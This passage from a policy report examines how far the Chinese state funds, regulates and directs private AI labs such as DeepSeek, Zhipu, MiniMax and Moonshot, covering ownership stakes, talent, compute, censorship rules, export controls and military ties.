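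Liang also sets his own aims. According to Jiang, he told investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. That goal differs from the state's if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use. Johnson says they want AGI, which would match Liang's goal, but Liang was funding that work before the state invested.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and the money behind the funds

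DeepSeek is unusual because its founder was rich enough to pay for it. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) compares DeepSeek with four other independent labs, using company registrations and stock exchange filings up to August 2026. WireScreen sells this kind of data, so it benefits if hidden shareholders seem important, but it is careful to distinguish share ownership from voting rights.

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has some of the closest state ties. It grew out of the computer science department at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, government bodies held 4.9 percent and Tsinghua held another 3.5 percent, but a founder group of eight shareholders who had agreed to act together held 30.2 percent.

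MiniMax listed a day later and looks much more like an American start-up. Its founder, Yan Junjie, held 72.1 percent of the votes at the listing, through shares with extra voting rights. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent. WireScreen reports no government stake in MiniMax, though the government could hold small stakes through the funds that invested in it.

| Lab | Founders' position | State holdings identified |
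|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 67% of shares, and control of the votes | About 5% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Chinese company | 18.1% of the Chinese company, through funds |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua |
| MiniMax | 72.1% of votes at listing | None reported |

*DeepSeek's figures are from November 2026 and include state-owned companies. The others come from WireScreen and count government bodies.*

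Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, shows that a lab's state ties are hard to judge from its reputation. None of the 13 direct shareholders in its Chinese company is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds among them to their own investors and found 18 government bodies with a combined stake of 18.1 percent. That is more than the government's stake in Zhipu, even though Zhipu has closer historical ties to a state institution.

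However, the largest of the 18 bodies is the national pension fund, with 7.4 percent, and others include the finance bureau of Shenzhen and the city government of Yangzhou. A pension fund that holds Moonshot shares through an investment fund may have had no say in choosing the company. The 18 bodies also have no obvious way to act together. The figure covers only the Chinese company, while foreign investors and founders often hold their shares through a parent company abroad.

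StepFun, a Shanghai lab, is the fifth company in the comparison. Shanghai state investors joined its January 2026 funding round, but WireScreen couldn't yet give their percentages because StepFun was being restructured. Tencent has invested in all five labs and Alibaba in three, even though both sell competing models. These two private companies appear more consistently among the labs' shareholders than any single arm of the state.

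### Who trained the researchers

The state's contribution is larger, and less disputed, in education. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) samples leading AI researchers through papers accepted at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and uses the country of their first degree as a proxy for origin. Researchers from China made up 29 percent of the sample in 2019 and 47 percent in 2022.

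Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of all researchers in the 2019 sample and 28 percent in the 2022 sample. The share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also followed up 100 researchers from China who had been working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and only ten had moved to Chinese institutions, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. China's growing share therefore seems to come more from researchers who never left than from those who returned.

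DeepSeek's staff fit that pattern. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, Hoover Institution, 2025) examines the people named on the company's research papers. Their brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), covers 223 contributors to five papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had some experience in the United States. A later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, reports that 70.3 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

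This is good evidence that DeepSeek depends on an education system that the state built and largely pays for, but poor evidence that the state directs the company. The same universities taught the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, and few people would claim that Beijing directs their work at Google or Meta. Public education increases the number of people in a country who can build AI, but it doesn't determine who employs them or what they make.

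### Who pays for compute

Chips are the reason DeepSeek needed so much money. 智东西 reports that during the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million. That is more than five times the price in most countries, because American export limits and a worldwide memory shortage have made such servers scarce. DeepSeek doubled its target during the round, both to keep up with these prices and to have reserves if the AI boom ended.

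With the whole October round, DeepSeek could buy about 5,500 of these servers at 19 million yuan each, for a total of 44,000 chips. The state-linked share would buy about 12,000 chips, and the 1 billion yuan from the National AI Industry Investment Fund would buy only about 420. DeepSeek also has to pay salaries and other costs, so the real numbers would be lower. But on these figures, private investors are paying for most of what DeepSeek can buy.

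Customers do not yet cover much of the labs' computing costs. The Asia Society analysts found that Chinese users pay for video generation but that text models earn little at home, so labs increasingly rely on revenue from abroad. For now, the big private technology companies can pay for computing with profits from their other businesses, which a start-up can't do. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

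State money matters more in making the chips. The national chip fund that people had expected to lead DeepSeek's first round dates from 2014. Its third phase, set up in 2024 with money from the finance ministry and state-owned banks, among others, has 344 billion yuan in capital. Alibaba's plan alone is slightly larger, but it pays for buying and running computing equipment, while the fund invests over many years in factories, machinery and materials. The fund also supports chips of every kind, so only part of its money helps AI.

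The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia depends on both state and private companies. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC has manufactured them. SMIC's shareholders include state-owned companies and the chip fund. Huawei says its employees own it. Trivium counted Huawei as private in its study of the registry but acknowledged that many people would disagree.

Officials have also tried to influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The high price of Nvidia servers a year later suggests that many Chinese buyers still want them, even when domestic chips are available. Pressure to buy Chinese chips is better evidence of state direction than most of the funding is, because it pushes companies towards something they would probably not have chosen.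 But American export limits also push companies towards Chinese chips, so a company that buys Huawei chips is not necessarily following Beijing's orders.

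## What the state can forbid or compel

Chinese officials can tell companies which chips to avoid. They can also halt a company's stock market listing, fine it, block its sale or keep its staff from travelling. But they can't order a discovery, so even a government that could veto everything its AI companies do might have little influence on what they invent.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. In July 2021 they opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it had listed in New York. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan describe these cases as part of a wider campaign in which officials also wrecked the private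 tutoring industry.

State bodies also gained board seats at some companies, in some cases through a special management share, or golden share, which is a small state stake that carries special rights. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed entity had bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. That director can see the company's plans and object to them, which an ordinary 1 percent shareholder could not do. But one director out of three can't set a research programme, and officials were probably more concerned with what the public reads and watches, since the subsidiary holds licences for news and video apps.

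The crackdown's effect on AI companies is hard to determine. The fall in private investment that Sheehan found after 2021 coincided with pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and American limits on chip exports, any of which could have deterred investors. The crackdown also mainly targeted companies in payments, online shopping and ride-hailing, so AI start-ups would have suffered mostly because investors wondered which companies would be targeted next.

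Some people conclude from these events that every company must try to anticipate the party's wishes, because if the party could humble Alibaba, no company is safe. Others conclude that companies had not always been carrying out the party's strategy, since if they had, officials would have had no need to punish them in public. Both could be right, because the first conclusion is about how companies behaved after 2020 and the second is about how independent they were that year.

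Fear is hard to test for because it can make companies obey without orders. Singer and Sheehan expect AI companies to be more hesitant now to depart from the party's unspoken norms, for example on safety. But a company can't anticipate what officials want without some idea of what that is. Liang started DeepSeek soon after the crackdown to build a kind of AI that party leaders had not planned for.

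### How officials write the rules

The rules for AI are less one-sided than the crackdown. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces their wording to the people who first proposed it. It describes a "policy funnel" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue about ideas from party ideology and foreign debates, and ministries turn some of those ideas into regulations.

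The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's anger in 2017 that software was choosing what news people saw in ByteDance's apps. After journalists and academics drew attention to the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers, officials added protections for those workers. Tencent had some influence on the next set of rules, in 2022. Officials were worried about deepfakes, and Tencent popularised a blander term, "deep synthesis", which ended up in the regulation. But the rules still require labels on synthetic content, real-name registration and "the correct political direction".

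Companies and scholars won more in 2023. On 11 April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee that training data and outputs were "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could have met. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had a particular interest because it had released Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier. The final version came out in July and included many of the scholars' suggestions. Developers now had to take steps to improve the accuracy of their training data, and the rules did not apply to research or to products that a company didn't offer to the Chinese public.

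Because of that exemption, a lab needs the CAC's permission under these rules to offer a model to the public, but not to train an experimental one.

It is less clear how much credit the critics deserve. Officials had good reasons to soften the draft regardless of Baidu's opinion of it. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese commentators asking why the breakthrough hadn't happened in China, five years after the national plan. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, whose main concern is the economy, was the second agency to sign the final rules, after the CAC. The critics won less strict content controls, but the CAC kept the principle of controlling content.

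### What censorship costs the labs

Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a developer must tell the CAC how it trained the model and on which datasets, and submit a security assessment of the model. CAC teams also check how reliably models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

This takes time. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, more than five months later, although officials were still writing the rules for most of that period. The wait probably hurts most at a company's first launch, since developers rarely file updates when they improve a model. The CAC has also been accepting more services, registering 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. If MLex's total of 748 by the end of 2025 counts the same thing, the CAC registered about 446 in 2025.

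Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have become less afraid of chatbots. Only one person sees a chatbot slip up about Tiananmen, while a social media post can reach millions.

Censorship's effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to determine. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), by the reporter Wenhao Ma, notes that many observers expected censorship to cripple them. Ernie Bot's launch seemed to confirm this, as Baidu showed only pre-recorded sessions and its chief executive admitted the model was "not perfect". DeepSeek and other companies have since worked under the same censorship and built models that compete well abroad.

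The success of Chinese models shows that political restrictions do too little damage to deter many customers, particularly when the models are cheap and free to download. A company that uses a Chinese model to write software may never ask it about Taiwan, but a historian would notice the problem at once. Measuring the damage would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the restrictions.

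Private companies also benefit from these controls. Singer and Sheehan argue that regulation and censorship shielded the home market from big Western competitors, which helped Chinese companies spread AI products quickly. This protection doesn't appear in any budget, but it could be worth more to a company like Baidu than most city subsidies. Beijing isn't responsible for all of it, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves don't offer their services in China.

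### Keeping AI in China

Since early 2025 officials have paid more attention to what leaves the country. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures, which Singer and Sheehan collected from press reports, come closer to controlling research than the 2023 rules do, because scientists learn a lot from meeting each other. They limit whom researchers can talk to or work for, but labs still choose what to research.

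Meta's attempt to buy Manus tested how far the veto extends. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries started investigating within two weeks, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that the deal was over and that it would stay independent.

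Beijing was able to stop one of the world's richest companies from buying a start-up that had already left China, a clear demonstration of its veto. Officials stepped in after private entrepreneurs had built the product, found a buyer and agreed a price.

In July Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks led by the commerce ministry that also covered transfers of training data and ways to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups.

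On 16 October, the government published a proposal to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The banned exports would include software that uses AI to write malicious code and models trained on sensitive national data. Other models would need an export licence if they met any of the conditions 荣 lists: training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, having at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ranking among the world's ten most capable models, or training on data that the state classes as important.

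The exemptions are broad. The rules wouldn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, website or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also wouldn't cover technology that is already public. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry told Xinhua would amount to approval on filing. The ministry also said, in answers CCTV News published, that it had listened to the main companies before drafting the list.

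These exemptions treat similar companies differently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot has published its model, so the controls would hardly affect it. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed and would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines. If the draft becomes law, it will give labs a reason to publish their models. That lends some support to the two House committees' claim that open release is a national strategy, at least for future models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing their models long before the draft existed, so the draft can't explain those releases.

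Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new procedure for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Reuters called this "state approval" in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), but "registration" is more accurate, because exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect. According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), MiniMax's registration also covers some models it has yet to release. The founder of one start-up told the news agency that small companies used to guess what the law allowed and held back abroad to be safe, so clearer rules might help them expand. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and it is not yet clear how strictly officials will apply the rules.

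### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they think China is behind and tighten it when they feel confident, which would explain this history.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, perhaps ahead in some areas | Crackdown and content rules |
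| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules |
| Early 2025 onwards | Confident again, with a weak economy | Unsettled when they wrote |

The theory fits the first three periods well, but three periods aren't many, and the crackdown had other causes. Xi was campaigning against inequality at the time, and the party wanted firm political control for its hundredth anniversary in 2021. The reasoning may also be circular, because outsiders infer the leaders' confidence partly from their policies. Singer and Sheehan made no firm prediction for the period after DeepSeek's breakthrough, because they thought technological success would push leaders towards control and the weak economy would push them the other way.

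Later events fit the theory only in part. Officials did tighten their control over exports, foreign buyers and researchers, but at home they were registering new AI services faster than ever. Their concern had shifted from what companies were doing to the Chinese public in 2021 to what Americans might get from Chinese companies in 2026. Insecurity could explain that shift as easily as confidence, since American labs were still ahead in October 2026 and Reuters reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Beijing. A simpler explanation seems to be that China now has AI companies that a rival would want to buy, and its government has started to guard them.

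### The army as a customer

The state might also direct private labs through military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and universities serve the armed forces, and vice versa. If the policy works as intended, who owns a lab matters less, because the armed forces can use its work either way.

The US Defense Department keeps a list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military. The June 2026 version names 188, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026). Listed companies don't face formal sanctions but can't get future contracts with the department, according to *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (Ynet, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu rejected the charge. In a statement quoted in *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (Global Times, 2026), Alibaba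 said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and threatened legal action. Beijing retaliated with export restrictions on ten American entities and procurement measures against 46 American companies, its commerce ministry said that month (MOFCOM, 2026).

Neither side is neutral. The list is a rival government's accusation, and Alibaba would lose business abroad if it admitted to working for the army. Even if the Pentagon is right about every company, a company can help the army without taking research orders from it. A cloud provider that sells computing time to a military hospital helps the army in some sense, but the sale gives the army no influence over the provider's next model.

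Ding argues that the army has had little to do with China's progress in AI. It buys some products from AI companies, such as speech recognition and translation for intelligence work and video surveillance for border defence, and its research on unmanned vehicles has helped civilian developers. But Ding expects a general-purpose technology to develop mainly where most of its users are, and the civilian economy has far more uses for AI than the army does. The main historical example is American electrification. Before 1898 the US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate systems became expensive, and the army eventually switched to alternating current.

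Ding also cites a contrary study by Vernon Ruttan, which found that military demand and investment were important sources of progress in six technologies. Many analysts also credit the Chinese army's early investment with the success of Beidou, China's satellite navigation system. Ding's argument is stronger on how AI spreads through an economy than on who produces the first breakthroughs. It also dates from 2022, before AI models could find and exploit security flaws well enough to worry governments.

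Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military AI whom Ding quotes, wrote in 2017 that AI innovation had moved to the private sector, and that Chinese leaders therefore wanted to transfer private progress quickly to the army. This common argument for taking military-civil fusion seriously assumes that companies make advances before the army does. The army does not need a company's cooperation to obtain open models, because it can download DeepSeek's models like anyone else.

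Evidence that the army was steering private AI would be, for example, a contract that paid for a lab's main research, or a project that a lab started or dropped because officers asked. The October draft would ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, which hints at closer ties in future. Officials evidently expect Chinese developers to build such agents, and the armed forces may well be paying for some of them.
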